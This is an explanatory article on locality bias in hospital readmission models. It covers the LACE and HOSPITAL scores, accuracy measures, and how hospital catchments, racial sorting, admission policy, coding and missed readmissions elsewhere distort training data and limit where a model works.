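# Locality bias in hospital readmission models: how the population a hospital serves limits where its model works

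## Readmission models and the local data they learn from

A hospital readmission is an admission within a set time, usually 30 days, of a patient's earlier discharge. Readmission models estimate how likely each patient about to go home is to be readmitted. They learn from past records, which often come from one hospital or a handful of hospitals. Each hospital has its own catchment, the area and population from which it draws its patients. If a model is used where the patients or their care are different, its estimates can be wrong in ways that nobody at the original hospital would have noticed, an error called locality bias.

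Researchers define readmission in different ways. In their survey of the field, *Predictive Modeling of Hospital Readmission*, Wang and Zhu (2021) count a return to the same or a different institution, typically within 30 or 90 days. In their notation, a patient's $j$-th visit is a readmission if $a_j - d_{j-1} \leq 30$, where $a_j$ is the day of that admission and $d_{j-1}$ is the day of the previous discharge. Other researchers exclude planned returns, such as scheduled chemotherapy, or count only returns to the hospital that discharged the patient, or include deaths. Two readmission models may therefore predict different outcomes.

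### What a high score sets in motion

The usual users of readmission models are discharge-planning nurses and case managers, who arrange a patient's medicines, home services and follow-up. *Thirty-Day Readmission Risk Stratification at Hospital Discharge* (Po, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model built for one hospital in Taiwan and gives example responses for each range of risk. Patients with a risk under about 13% would get standard education and routine follow-up. Between 13% and 30%, a nurse would follow up and check their medicines. From 30% to 77%, a case manager would review the patient and consider home care or long-term care. Above 77%, a team from several disciplines would consider intensive follow-up or a place in a facility.

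A later discharge is another possible response. In *Health system-scale language models are all-purpose prediction engines*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2023), who worked with the NYU Langone hospitals in New York, suggest follow-up calls for low-risk patients and taking care not to send high-risk patients home too early. Neither team tested these responses, and the scores did not affect any patient's treatment in either study.

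Hospitals want readmission models because they cannot give every patient the most intensive support, and simpler methods of choosing patients work poorly. The Taiwanese hospital already had a rule for flagging high-risk patients. Of the discharges the rule flagged, 24.5% were followed by a return within 30 days, compared with 19.6% of the rest.

Hospitals in the United States also have a financial reason to lower their readmission rates, and so to identify beforehand the patients likely to return. Since October 2012, the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program has cut payments to hospitals with excess readmissions among patients on Medicare, the federal insurance scheme mainly for older people. According to the *Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program* page of the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the programme, the cut can reach 3% and applies to a hospital's base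 payments for all its fee-for-service Medicare patients, not just those who were readmitted. The programme covers heart attack, heart failure, pneumonia, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, coronary bypass surgery, and hip or knee replacement. Sepsis will count from fiscal year 2030, according to CMS's *FY 2027 Hospital Inpatient Prospective Payment System* (2026). Wang and Zhu report that 83% of the 3,129 general hospitals assessed were penalised, and they describe a wave of modelling research that followed the programme.

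CMS uses its readmission measure to grade hospitals, not to score individual patients. It counts unplanned returns within 30 days to the same or another acute care hospital, for any diagnosis. It then divides each hospital's predicted rate by its expected rate to get an "excess readmission ratio", and compares that ratio with those of hospitals that treat a similar share of low-income patients.

### LACE, HOSPITAL and the models that read notes

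The best-known tools for individual patients are point scores simple enough to add up on paper. To build the LACE index, van Walraven, Dhalla and colleagues (*Derivation and validation of an index to predict early death*, 2010) collected 48 variables on 4,812 patients from 11 hospitals in Ontario, Canada. Only four were independently associated with death or unplanned readmission within 30 days, and the index is named after their initials.

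| LACE item | Points |
|---|---|
| **L**ength of stay | Under 1 day: 0; 1 day: 1; 2 days: 2; 3 days: 3; 4–6 days: 4; 7–13 days: 5; 14 days or more: 7 |
| **A**cute (emergency) admission | Yes: 3 |
| **C**omorbidity (Charlson score) | 0: 0; 1: 1; 2: 2; 3: 3; 4 or more: 5 |
| **E**mergency department visits in the previous six months | 0: 0; 1: 1; 2: 2; 3: 3; 4 or more: 4 |

The Charlson score is a sum of its own. A past heart attack, peripheral vascular disease, cerebrovascular disease or uncomplicated diabetes adds 1 point. Heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, mild liver disease or cancer adds 2, dementia or connective tissue disease 3, more serious liver disease or HIV infection 4, and metastatic cancer 6. (Wang and Zhu's survey reprints the LACE table with 7 points for four or more emergency visits. That is a misprint: the scale would then run to 22, and it stops at 19.)

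An invented patient, a woman of 74 with heart failure and uncomplicated diabetes, was admitted as an emergency and stayed five days. She had visited the emergency department once in the previous six months. Her length of stay gives her 4 points and the emergency admission adds 3. Her Charlson score of 3 (2 for heart failure, 1 for diabetes) adds another 3, and the earlier visit adds 1. The total is 11, for which van Walraven and colleagues give an expected risk of 14.4%. This makes her high risk by the usual bands, in which 0 to 4 is low, 5 to 9 moderate and 10 or more high. *Impact of social determinants of health on improving the LACE index* (Belouali, Bai and colleagues, 2022) also uses these bands.

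The step from points to percentages follows a logistic formula,

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\alpha + \beta s)}},$$

where $s$ is the score. The published risks run from 2.0% at a score of 0 to 43.7% at 19, which implies that $\alpha$ is about −3.9 and $\beta$ about 0.19, so that each extra point multiplies the odds by roughly 1.2. Both constants come from the Ontario patients, 8.0% of whom died or had an unplanned readmission. They come, moreover, from a selected group of them: the study left out nursing-home residents, people with cognitive impairment and people without a telephone. Van Walraven and colleagues themselves warn against relying on the index in populations that took no part in its derivation.

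The HOSPITAL score has seven items and a maximum of 13 points. Donzé, Williams and colleagues tested the version below on 117,065 discharges from nine hospitals in the United States, Canada, Israel and Switzerland (*International Validity of the “HOSPITAL” Score to Predict 30-day Potentially Avoidable Readmissions*, 2016).

| HOSPITAL item | Points |
|---|---|
| **H**emoglobin at discharge below 12 g/dL | 1 |
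| Discharge from an **O**ncology service | 2 |
| **S**odium at discharge below 135 mmol/L | 1 |
| Any coded **P**rocedure during the stay | 1 |
| **I**ndex admission **T**ype urgent or emergency | 1 |
| **A**dmissions in the previous year | 0–1: 0; 2–5: 2; more than 5: 5 |
| **L**ength of stay of 5 days or more | 2 |

The original score gave a point for a single earlier admission. Donzé and colleagues had to drop that point because two of the nine hospitals recorded at least one earlier admission for every patient, presumably because their systems counted the current stay. Hospitals may define even a simple variable like "admissions last year" differently.

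Suppose the woman with heart failure has normal blood values, had no procedure, and had at most one admission in the past year. HOSPITAL then gives her 3 points, 1 for the urgent admission and 2 for the five-day stay, which puts her in its low-risk band. LACE rated her high risk. The scores disagree partly because they predict different outcomes. LACE predicts death or any unplanned return, while HOSPITAL predicts only potentially avoidable returns to the same hospital. An algorithm first excludes returns that were foreseeable or that involve a newly affected organ system. A nurse who sees only "high" or "low" would not know that the outcomes differ.

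Newer models use the text of clinical notes. NYUTron, the model of Jiang, Liu and colleagues, learned from 7.25 million notes at NYU Langone and calculates the risk of readmission when the physician signs the discharge note. For *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained larger models on clinical records and internet text. Both these and general-purpose language models predicted readmission poorly until they were fine-tuned, meaning trained further on a smaller set of examples of the task.

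### How to tell whether a model works

Belouali and colleagues calculated LACE scores for 316,558 adult inpatients in Maryland in 2019, of whom 11.19% had an unplanned readmission. Shrunk to 100 patients, with 10 points as the cut-off for high risk, their counts look like this:

| | Came back | Did not come back | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked high risk (LACE 10 or more) | 6 | 22 | 28 |
| Not marked high risk | 5 | 67 | 72 |
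| Total | 11 | 89 | 100 |

The false negative rate is the share of returning patients whom the model failed to mark, here 5 of 11, or 45%. The false positive rate is the share of the other patients whom it marked, here 22 of 89, or 25%. Patients the model misses go home with routine advice and come back, while those it marks wrongly take up nurses' time that other patients could have used.

Flagging more patients reduces missed readmissions but increases false alarms. Belouali and colleagues refitted a regression to the Maryland data and changed the threshold, which lowered the false negative rate to 27% but raised the false positive rate to 43%. In a live run from January to April 2022, NYUTron missed only 18% of the 3,271 readmissions, but it flagged about 13,000 of 29,286 discharges, including about 40% of those not followed by a readmission.

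The AUC, or area under the curve, measures discrimination, meaning how well a model ranks patients by risk, and it does not require a cut-off. Pairing each of the 11 patients who came back with each of the 89 who did not gives 979 pairs. The AUC is the share of pairs in which the patient who came back has the higher score, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. LACE as a plain score had an AUC of 0.68 in Maryland, which corresponds to about 666 of the 979 pairs.

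HOSPITAL reached 0.72 in its international test, and NYUTron reached 0.787 in its live run. Notes may not be essential, though. *Knowledge-Enriched Structured EHR Features for 30-Day Hospital Readmission Prediction on MIMIC-IV* (2026) describes a model that used only structured records from a research database and reached 0.743, on par with note-based approaches.

These numbers are not directly comparable, because the patients and the outcomes both differ. Planned returns, for example, are easy to predict. Po and colleagues reached an AUC of 0.816 when they counted them. When they removed the stays that the hospital had labelled as planned and refitted the model, the AUC fell to 0.726.

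AUC depends only on how a model ranks patients by risk, so a model with a good AUC can still predict the wrong percentages. Halving every predicted risk would leave the AUC unchanged. Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed rates. In a well-calibrated model, about 20% of patients with a predicted risk of 20% are readmitted. In the Taiwanese test year, the average prediction of 21.8% was close to the observed rate of 20.7%. LACE was also fairly well calibrated on a million other discharges in Ontario, with a median gap of 1.6 percentage points between expected and observed rates, although those patients came from the same province as the patients used to develop it.

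For the HOSPITAL score, Donzé and colleagues report predicted risks of 5.8%, 11.9% and 22.8% in the low, intermediate and high bands, and observed rates that match to one decimal place. This match probably makes the score look more accurate than it is, because their regression had a separate term for each of the nine hospitals, which would account for differences in overall readmission rates before anyone checked the fit. Another hospital that adopted the score would have no such term.

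### Data locality

The data from Ontario, Maryland, New York and one hospital in Taiwan are all local, and Wang and Zhu treat that as a problem in its own right. They name "data locality" as one of two common biases in medical data. It concerns the inputs, they write, meaning which kinds of patients the sample contains. The other bias is imbalance, which concerns the outcome, since far fewer patients return than do not.

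Wang and Zhu point out that hospitals serve regions whose populations differ, especially in race and average income. At some hospitals, most patients therefore belong to one ethnic group, such as Latino or Asian. They call the information from these hospitals "biased for readmission research". They add that patients with little money may be unwilling to continue treatment after discharge even when they have not improved, which leaves gaps in the data.

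They add that the choice of which visits represent a patient can also distort the data, citing a study which found that using only each patient's first discharge makes the readmission rate look too low. They recommend ensemble and federated learning, two ways of drawing on several hospitals' data, because privacy rules keep hospitals from pooling their records.

All of this is plausible, but Wang and Zhu assert the effect without measuring it. They give no figure for how much accuracy a model loses outside the region where it was trained, and no data to support ranking race and income above other regional differences. They say that readmission models often perform disappointingly on new health records, but they don't show that locality is the cause.

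"Biased" is also a loose word for what they describe. A model trained on records from a hospital with mostly Latino patients may work very well for that hospital's next Latino patient. Problems arise when the model is used at another hospital, or for the first hospital's few patients from other groups. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* (Wang, Landers and colleagues, 2022) gives a more precise term, population bias, for training data that do not adequately represent the population in which the model will operate. By that definition, nobody can call a dataset biased without saying where the model will be used.

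The same paper gives a reason to doubt that locality bias comes only from differences in a model's inputs. Readmission is a measure of hospital use, which Wang, Landers and colleagues point out depends on insurance, access, willingness to seek care and the resources of local hospitals as well as on need. Two regions with equally sick patients could therefore have different readmission rates, and a model trained in one would then be inaccurate in the other even if the patients' recorded data were the same.

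Wang and Zhu also move rather quickly from the people of a region to the patients of its hospitals, who are a different group. Residents become patients only if they fall ill or give birth, reach the hospital and are admitted, and each step selects some groups more than others. In the Maryland data, 61.6% of the adult inpatients were women, compared with an average of 51.6% in the counties where they lived. Childbirth probably accounts for much of the difference. That gap is for all the state's hospitals combined. A single hospital's patients can differ more from the local population, because people nearby may go elsewhere and others may travel in. Researchers then exclude some patients, such as the nursing-home residents left out of LACE. Census figures on race and income around a hospital are therefore a poor substitute for a count of the patients whose records trained the model.

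## How a hospital's catchment shapes its records

A readmission model usually learns from a table with one row for each discharge. To appear in it, a person has to live within reach of the hospital, have some way of paying, go there rather than to another hospital, and seem ill enough to its doctors to be admitted. Staff then record only some of the patient's health problems. A later readmission appears in the table only if whoever builds it finds out. Each of these steps can distort the table in a different way.

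### Getting to the hospital

Who counts as living near a hospital depends on how its market is defined. Akré, Chyn and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Local-Area Racial Segregation for Medicare Hospital Admissions*, define a hospital's market as every ZIP code whose centre is within 30 minutes' drive. By that definition, the Black share of admissions at Alton Memorial Hospital in Illinois is 28 percentage points below the Black share in its market. With a 15-minute limit, the gap is less than 1 point. The patients are the same in both calculations, so people living 15 to 30 minutes away are evidently much more likely to be Black than those living closer. Driving time also measures access only for people with cars. Akré and colleagues acknowledge that an expressway can put a hospital out of reach of people who live close to it but have no car.

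Insurance further limits which patients a hospital sees. Much of the US research on where patients go uses data from fee-for-service Medicare, whose members can choose any hospital that accepts Medicare. Akré, Chyn and colleagues (2025), in *The association between local hospital segregation and hospital quality for medicare enrollees*, left out members of Medicare Advantage, the privately run alternative, because those plans often limit members to a narrow network of hospitals. Someone in such a plan may never appear in the records of a nearby hospital.

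Medicare Advantage members also seem to be readmitted less often. *Racial Disparities in 30-Day Readmission Rates Among Medicare Patients* (Rivera-Hernandez, Rahman and colleagues, 2019) covers 1.8 million patients in skilled nursing facilities and reports readmission rates about 1 to 2 percentage points lower in Medicare Advantage than in fee-for-service Medicare. A model built on fee-for-service claims could therefore overstate the risk for Medicare Advantage members. It is unclear from this comparison whether healthier people join the plans or the plans keep people out of hospital. Younger adults may have no insurance, and many of those without it rely on safety-net hospitals, which treat patients regardless of their ability to pay.

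The patient, a family doctor, a specialist or an ambulance crew chooses the hospital. Butler, Riley and colleagues (2026), in *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare*, point out that a model built on hospital patients may give the wrong risks in primary care, where people are at an earlier stage of illness and no doctor has yet filtered them. Something similar happens between hospitals. A referral centre receives patients whom smaller hospitals have assessed and found too difficult, and its records will contain few of the patients those hospitals kept.

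### Hospitals minutes apart, with different patients

In the United States, this sorting strongly follows race, even though Medicare forced hospitals to desegregate in 1966. *Hospitals That Serve Many Black Patients Have Lower Revenues and Profits* (2022) reports that 5% of hospitals cared for 44% of Black Medicare patients in 2004. Holaday, Kung and colleagues (2026) report in *Upstream Factors Associated With Hospitalization in Black- and Minority-Serving Hospitals* that 12% of hospitals accounted for half of all Black Medicare patients' hospital stays in 2019. Patients may have spread out a little between those years, but the two figures are weak evidence of a trend because the first is a share of patients and the second is a share of stays.

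Poor patients are also concentrated, often in the same places. A team led by Ashish Jha of Harvard compared the hospitals that had the lowest quality and highest costs with those that did well on both. The Commonwealth Fund's *New Study* (2011) reports that the worse group had twice the proportion of elderly Black patients, with a similar pattern for elderly Hispanic patients and those on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes.

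Holaday and colleagues used a national survey of 8,735 older Medicare patients who were hospitalized between 2011 and 2020. They call a hospital "Black-serving" if it is in the top tenth nationally for discharges of Black patients, or if the Black share of its discharges is more than twice the Black share of the surrounding region's population. These hospitals treated 43.1% of the Black patients and 9.8% of the white patients. Among their patients, 29.6% had Medicaid as well as Medicare, compared with 15.8% at other hospitals, and 30.9% came from the most deprived ZIP codes, compared with 13.5%. A model trained at a Black-serving hospital therefore learns from patients who differ from other hospitals' patients in both race and income, and it will be hard to tell which difference mattered.

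Where people live accounts for part of the sorting. With other factors held equal, patients from the most deprived areas had twice the odds of a stay in a Black-serving hospital as those from the least deprived, and patients from highly segregated regions had about three times the odds of those from regions with little segregation. For planned stays, Holaday and colleagues found no independent effect of race or regional segregation, but they could easily have missed one, because only 1,929 of the stays were planned and presumably few of those were of Black patients. If the finding holds, the sorting happens mainly in emergencies, which is how most unplanned readmissions begin.

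Hospitals are somewhat less racially segregated than neighbourhoods. One common measure of segregation is the percentage of people who would have to move for every neighbourhood, or every hospital, to have the same racial make-up. In *Segregated Patterns of Hospital Care Delivery and Health Outcomes*, Lin, Hammond and colleagues (2023) found that this percentage for Black and white people averaged 40 for neighbourhoods and 23 for hospitals across 280 hospital regions. Washington, DC, was an exception, with 50 for neighbourhoods and 55 for hospitals.

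To separate the sorting of patients from the segregation of housing, Akré and colleagues (in their 2024 paper) subtracted one share from another:

$$\text{LHS}_i = \text{HR}_i - \text{MR}_i.$$

Here $\text{HR}_i$ is the Black share of hospital $i$'s admissions from its 30-minute market, and $\text{MR}_i$ is the Black share of admissions to any hospital among people who live in that market. A hospital that drew patients from its market at random would score close to 0. East Orange General Hospital in New Jersey had the highest score, 74.1 points, because Black patients made up 88.3% of its admissions but 14.2% of its market's. A model builder who used figures for the surrounding area to describe that hospital's patients would greatly underestimate the share who are Black.

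Of the 1,991 hospitals in the sample, 896 had a significantly larger share of Black patients than their market and 684 had a significantly smaller one, or 79.4% in total. The average gap was modest, at 6.8 percentage points among hospitals above their market and 4.6 among those below it. At a hospital with thousands of admissions, a gap of only a point or two can be statistically significant. Large gaps occurred mostly in certain cities. In Detroit, 21.2% of patients would have to change hospital for every hospital to match its market, but the figure reached 5% in fewer than a third of regions. The sample excluded more than half of US hospitals, chiefly those with few Medicare patients or few Black patients.

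### Readmission by race and by hospital

If patients of different races merely went to different hospitals and then did equally well, the sorting would matter less to a readmission model. They do not. Joynt, Orav and Jha (2011), in *Thirty-day readmission rates for medicare beneficiaries by race and site of care*, examined more than 3.1 million Medicare patients who left hospital between 2006 and 2008 after a heart attack, heart failure or pneumonia. They called a hospital minority-serving if it was in the top tenth for its proportion of Black patients. After a heart attack, these percentages came back within 30 days:

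| | Other hospitals | Minority-serving hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| White patients | 20.9% | 24.6% |
| Black patients | 23.3% | 26.4% |

Readmission rates in the table differ more between the two groups of hospitals than between Black and white patients within either group. White patients at minority-serving hospitals had a rate 3.7 percentage points higher than white patients elsewhere, while the gap between Black and white patients was 2.4 points at the other hospitals and 1.8 at the minority-serving ones. Heart failure and pneumonia showed similar patterns. The results held when Joynt and colleagues adjusted for the hospitals' characteristics, including signs that they treated many poor patients. Medicare claims can't show why the hospitals differ. The cause could be worse care, fewer clinics and pharmacies near the patients' homes, or illness that the diagnosis codes do not capture.

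Later studies found both gaps again. Rivera-Hernandez and colleagues found that Black patients in nursing facilities returned to hospital more often than white patients in the same facility. *Racial and Ethnic Differences in 30-Day Hospital Readmissions* (2019) covers adults with diabetes who had commercial insurance or Medicare Advantage. Black patients came back more often than expected at every kind of hospital except those with fewer than 50 beds, where rates were low for everyone. Differences in income, other illnesses and place of care did not explain the gap. Since everyone in the study had insurance, it probably understates the national gap.

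Akré and colleagues (2025) compared hospitals' Black share of admissions, relative to their market, with their CMS quality star ratings. Each 10-point increase in this relative share was associated with a 7.9-point higher probability of a one- or two-star rating. Hospitals with a disproportionately large Black share did worse on six of the rating's seven components, including readmission. Akré and colleagues warn that the readmission scores may not adjust properly for how ill each hospital's patients are.

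A model trained at one hospital cannot learn how the site affects readmission risk, because all of its patients share that site. Any increase or decrease in risk due to the site becomes part of the model's baseline and remains there when the model is used at another hospital.

### People who never get a bed

A hospital's records include only people who come in. Someone who stays home with chest pain because of the bill, the distance or a bad experience on an earlier visit is not recorded, so a hospital that serves many such people sees only a selected and probably sicker fraction of them.

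Rates of preventable admission, meaning admissions that good outpatient care can often avoid, are indirect evidence of a population's access to care. Lin and colleagues report that, for chronic conditions such as diabetes, asthma and heart failure, the median region had 4,535 admissions per 100,000 Black Medicare patients and 2,632 per 100,000 white ones. For dehydration, pneumonia and urinary infections, the rates were 732 for Black patients and 1,107 for white patients. The higher rate of chronic-condition admissions among Black patients is consistent with a shortage of outpatient care that leads to emergencies. Their lower rate for the other conditions is harder to interpret, because it could mean fewer infections or more infections that weren't treated in hospital, and a model builder who has only admissions data can't tell which.

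The same thing can happen after discharge, and Wang and Zhu suspect it does among poorer patients. It then affects the outcome the model is supposed to predict, because a patient who needed to come back but didn't looks the same in the training table as one who recovered. If poor patients stay away more often, the model will underestimate their risk, and a hospital that uses it will offer them less help.

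A patient who dies at home also counts as "not readmitted" unless the outcome includes death, as it does in LACE. Wang and Zhu cite research in which hospitals with low mortality tended to have higher readmission rates. This may be partly because only patients who survive can be readmitted.

### How admission policy can make asthma look protective

Doctors decide which patients to admit, and their standards vary between hospitals. Butler and colleagues show how these decisions can create a false pattern in a hospital's records. In their example, heart failure and severe asthma are unrelated in the general population, but either can be a reason to admit someone. The model is trained on data from a specialised hospital with a strict admission policy, then used at a community hospital with a more inclusive one.

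The figures in this example are invented. In each of two towns, 10,000 people with heart failure seek care, and 2,000 of them also have severe asthma. Heart failure is severe in 30% of people, whether or not they have asthma. Of those with severe heart failure, 40% return to hospital within 30 days, compared with 10% of the rest, and asthma doesn't change these rates. One town has a strict hospital, which admits everyone with severe heart failure or severe asthma but only 10% of people with neither. The other has a community hospital, which admits everyone.

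| | Severe asthma | No severe asthma |
|---|---|---|
| Strict hospital: admitted | 2,000 | 2,960 |
| Strict hospital: came back | 380 (19%) | 1,016 (34%) |
| Community hospital: admitted | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| Community hospital: came back | 380 (19%) | 1,520 (19%) |

At the strict hospital, asthma seems to cut the risk of readmission by almost half because patients without asthma needed another reason to be admitted. Severe heart failure affects 81% of them, but only 30% of the patients with asthma. Epidemiologists call admission a collider here, meaning a variable with two causes. Looking only at admitted patients makes the two causes appear related even though they are not. A model that learned this pattern would predict a 34% risk of readmission for the community hospital's patients without asthma, but 19% of them return.

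The false pattern depends on the strict hospital not having recorded how severe each patient's heart failure was. If it had, a model could compare patients with equally severe heart failure, and asthma would no longer be a predictor. Hospital records in general capture severity poorly.

Butler and colleagues propose to weight each training patient by

$$W = \frac{1}{P(S=1 \mid A, H)},$$

where $S=1$ means that the hospital admitted the patient, $A$ is asthma and $H$ is heart failure. In the invented example, the 560 admitted patients with neither severe condition would each count ten times, and everyone else once. The group without asthma then stands for 8,000 people, of whom 1,520 return, and its rate falls to the correct 19%. To find the weights, though, one has to know how many people the hospital sent home and what was wrong with them, and as the paper acknowledges, that takes data on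 people who were never patients. Had the strict hospital turned all of the milder cases away, there would be nobody left to weight.

The paper does not mention that its weights reconstruct the whole population of people who seek care, while the model will score only people whom the community hospital admits. If that hospital also turns some people away, asthma and heart failure will be related among its patients too, though less strongly. The right weight would then be the chance of admission at the community hospital divided by the chance at the strict one. Asthma and heart failure may also be related before any selection by hospitals, since smoking and obesity could contribute to both. The example shows how an admission policy can create a false predictor, but because it is invented, it is not evidence of how often this happens in real readmission data.

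### What staff write down

Two hospitals can produce different records for the same patient. Butler and colleagues give several reasons. One clinic measures weight and height, while another asks the patient. Different monitors give different readings. COVID-19 didn't have its own diagnosis code until April 2020, so earlier cases were recorded as pneumonia or acute respiratory distress. Even a count of past emergency visits can depend on how someone extracts it from the database.

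Most readmission models rely on diagnosis codes. Doctors in some parts of the United States order more tests and see their patients more often than doctors elsewhere, so their patients acquire longer lists of diagnoses. Financial incentives to code thoroughly add to the differences. Insurers often pay more for a patient with more recorded illness, and Medicare bases its readmission penalties on an expected rate that it sets partly from the recorded diagnoses of a hospital's patients.

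A patient's predicted risk depends partly on which conditions the hospital finds and records. The 74-year-old woman with heart failure and diabetes had a Charlson score of 3, a LACE score of 11, and a predicted risk of about 14%. With no change in her health, her Charlson score would be 2, her LACE score 10, and her risk about 12% if the hospital's coders had left out her diabetes. If a hospital that tests more had also found and recorded chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, her Charlson score would be 5, her LACE score 13, and her risk about 20%, again with no change in her health.

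Coding habits also change how sick the average patient with a recorded diagnosis is. Butler and colleagues mention the "Will Rogers" phenomenon from cancer care, in which a more sensitive test moves patients from one stage of disease to another and changes the figures for both stages, although nobody's health has changed. The same can happen with readmission rates. Suppose a hospital discharges 1,000 patients. Of the 300 with recorded kidney disease, 60 return (20%), and of the other 700, 50 return (7.1%). A second hospital has exactly the same patients but tests more, and records mild kidney disease in another 150, of whom 15 return. Now 75 of the 450 patients with recorded kidney disease return (16.7%), and 35 of the other 550 return (6.4%). Both rates are lower than at the first hospital, although the same 110 patients return. A model that applied the first hospital's rates to the second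 would predict about 129 returns instead of 110.

Diagnosis codes can hide differences between groups of patients as well as create them. In the survey that Holaday and colleagues used, insurance claims listed an average of 8.9 chronic conditions for patients at Black-serving hospitals and 8.7 for patients elsewhere. But 42.1% of the patients at Black-serving hospitals needed help with at least one everyday activity, such as washing or dressing, compared with 33.4% of the others. Either the illnesses were equally common but more disabling among patients at Black-serving hospitals, or doctors had recorded fewer of those patients' illnesses. Either way, a model given only the list of conditions would treat the two groups as about equally frail.

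### Which returns the hospital sees

A patient discharged from one hospital may be readmitted to another. Medicare's penalty programme counts this as a readmission because it uses claims that track patients across hospitals. When a model's labels come from one hospital system's records, as NYUTron's do, a patient readmitted outside that system is labelled as not readmitted. Among older Medicare patients, probably around one readmission in five is to a different hospital.

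The share varies a lot around that average, since it must depend on which other hospitals are within reach. In the sample Akré and colleagues studied in 2024, 15% of hospitals had at most one competitor within 30 minutes' drive, and 51% had six or more. An isolated hospital will see nearly all of its patients' readmissions, while one in a big city may miss many. The share probably also varies by patient within one hospital. An ambulance may take people who live at the edge of the catchment to a nearer hospital, and people who change insurance may have to change hospitals.

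The effect on the labels is easy to write down. If a group's true readmission rate is $r$, and a share $m$ of its returns are to other hospitals, the recorded rate is

$$r_{\text{recorded}} = r(1 - m).$$

If $m$ is the same for everyone, the recorded rates are all too low by the same proportion. The model will rank patients correctly but give percentages that are too small. The problem is worse when $m$ differs between groups. Suppose 20% of the patients who live near the hospital return, but one in ten of those returns is to another hospital. The hospital records 18%. Of the patients who live far away, 22% return, but three in ten of those returns are to other hospitals, so the hospital records 15.4%. A model trained on these labels would predict a lower risk for patients who live far away, and a hospital using it would send the follow-up nurse to the wrong group. The AUC would not reveal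 the error if the test patients' labels came from the same records.

Some returns to the original hospital also go uncounted. A patient who comes to the emergency department and goes home the same night is not counted as a readmission. Wang and Zhu describe research finding that, under the penalty programme, hospitals became less likely to admit patients who came to the emergency department within 30 days of discharge. The policy that made hospitals want readmission models may therefore have changed what the models' labels mean, and records from before and after it may not be comparable.

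### The places behind the datasets

These distortions arise inside particular hospitals, so it matters which hospitals supply the data. Kaushal, Altman and Langlotz (2020), in *Toward Fairness in Health Care Training Data*, looked at 74 studies, published from 2015 to 2019, that had trained algorithms on US patients. They could identify where the patients came from in 56. California appeared in 22 of these, Massachusetts in 15 and New York in 14. No other state appeared in more than five, and 34 states appeared in none. At least one of the top three states supplied patients to 71% of the 56 studies, and about 60% used patients only from those states, according to Stanford HAI's *The Geographic Bias in Medical AI Tools* (2020).

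These figures cover deep learning for diagnosis, much of it from images, and not readmission, though people often cite them as if they applied to medical prediction in general. The researchers also did not test whether the algorithms worked worse in the missing states. A state is also a very coarse unit. *Use of hospitals in the New York City Metropolitan Region, by race* (2022) found considerable racial and ethnic segregation among the region's hospitals, even within a single county, so "patients from New York" could describe several quite different training sets.

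In a worldwide count, *Sources of bias in artificial intelligence that perpetuate healthcare disparities* (Celi, Cellini and colleagues, 2022) estimated that 40.8% of the datasets in clinical AI papers from 2019 were from the United States and 13.7% were from China. This count has similar limits, since radiology made up two fifths of the papers. The estimate is also rough because it combines two random samples whose American shares, 48.8% and 32.7%, differ by more than chance would readily explain.

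*Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* (2024) counts more than 350 published readmission models. Many of them use the same few datasets.

| Dataset | Places covered | Race recorded | Income recorded | Returns to other hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC | One hospital in Boston | Yes | No | Not visible |
| eICU | Intensive-care units in about 200 US hospitals | Yes | No | Not visible |
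| Diabetes set | 130 US hospitals, 1999–2008 | Yes | No | Not visible outside the reporting system |
| Nationwide Readmissions Database | A sample of US states | No | By ZIP code only | Visible within a state |
| State Inpatient Databases | All participating states | In some states | In some states, through the ZIP code | Visible in some states |

MIMIC has the richest clinical detail but the narrowest catchment, so a model trained on it alone reflects only one teaching hospital's patients. eICU covers many more hospitals, but only patients ill enough for intensive care. The diabetes dataset is broad, but its last patients left hospital four years before the readmission penalties began, so it reflects none of the changes the penalties caused.

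The Nationwide Readmissions Database tracks patients who return to a different hospital, but not across state lines or from one year to the next, according to the Society of General Internal Medicine (SGIM). It therefore misses the readmission of a patient who lives near a state border and returns to a hospital on the other side, or who goes home in late December and comes back in January. The database also withholds the hospitals' names, SGIM notes, so researchers cannot look up what kind of area each one serves.

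The *Overview of the Nationwide Readmissions Database (NRD)*, from the federal Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, lists the patient's age, sex, type of insurance and urban or rural location among the database's contents. Income appears only as a quartile for the patient's ZIP code, so a poor patient in a rich area gets the same value as their neighbours. The 2019 file doesn't include race or ethnicity, according to the University of Louisville's *Data Brief*. Someone who trains a model on that file, a broad sample of American discharges, therefore has no way to check whether the model works as well for Black patients as for white ones.

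A large dataset that records race may still include only a small share of patients from some groups. *Timing of 30-Day Hospital Readmission Risk and Its Implications for Clinical Utility* (2026) describes a model developed on 617,841 discharges, 90.3% of them of white patients and 4.0% of Black patients. That 4.0% is 24,882 discharges, about five times the total number of patients in the study that produced LACE. This may be plenty of data to learn from, but a model that fits the average discharge will mainly fit white patients. The data also won't help if they come from hospitals unlike the ones where most Black patients go.

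The State Inpatient Databases come closest to a full count of US hospital discharges, with about 90% of them, according to AHRQ's *SID Related Reports*. But only 36 of the 49 organisations that collect the data release their files through the central distributor, and each controls which fields it releases, as AHRQ explains. *Data resource profile* (2019) lists race, ZIP code and the variables that link one patient's stays among the fields that vary by state. A researcher who wants to compare readmission by race, including returns to other hospitals, has to use the states that release both race and the linking variables, so the sample depends on who lives in those states.

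## Why a model fitted to one population can misjudge another

For each past discharge, a readmission model has the recorded inputs $x$, such as age, diagnoses and earlier admissions, and the outcome $y$, which is 1 if the patient came back and 0 otherwise. The distribution of these pairs at a hospital is the product of two parts:

$$p(x,y) = p(x)\,p(y \mid x).$$

$p(x)$ is how common patients with records $x$ are, and $p(y \mid x)$ is the chance that such a patient is readmitted. The subscript 0 marks the source hospital, whose data trained the model, and 1 marks the target hospital, where staff use it. Covariate shift means that the hospitals treat different mixes of patients, or $p_0(x) \neq p_1(x)$. Outcome shift means that patients with identical records have different risks at the two hospitals, or $p_0(y \mid x) \neq p_1(y \mid x)$. Butler and colleagues write that both usually change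 at once in healthcare.

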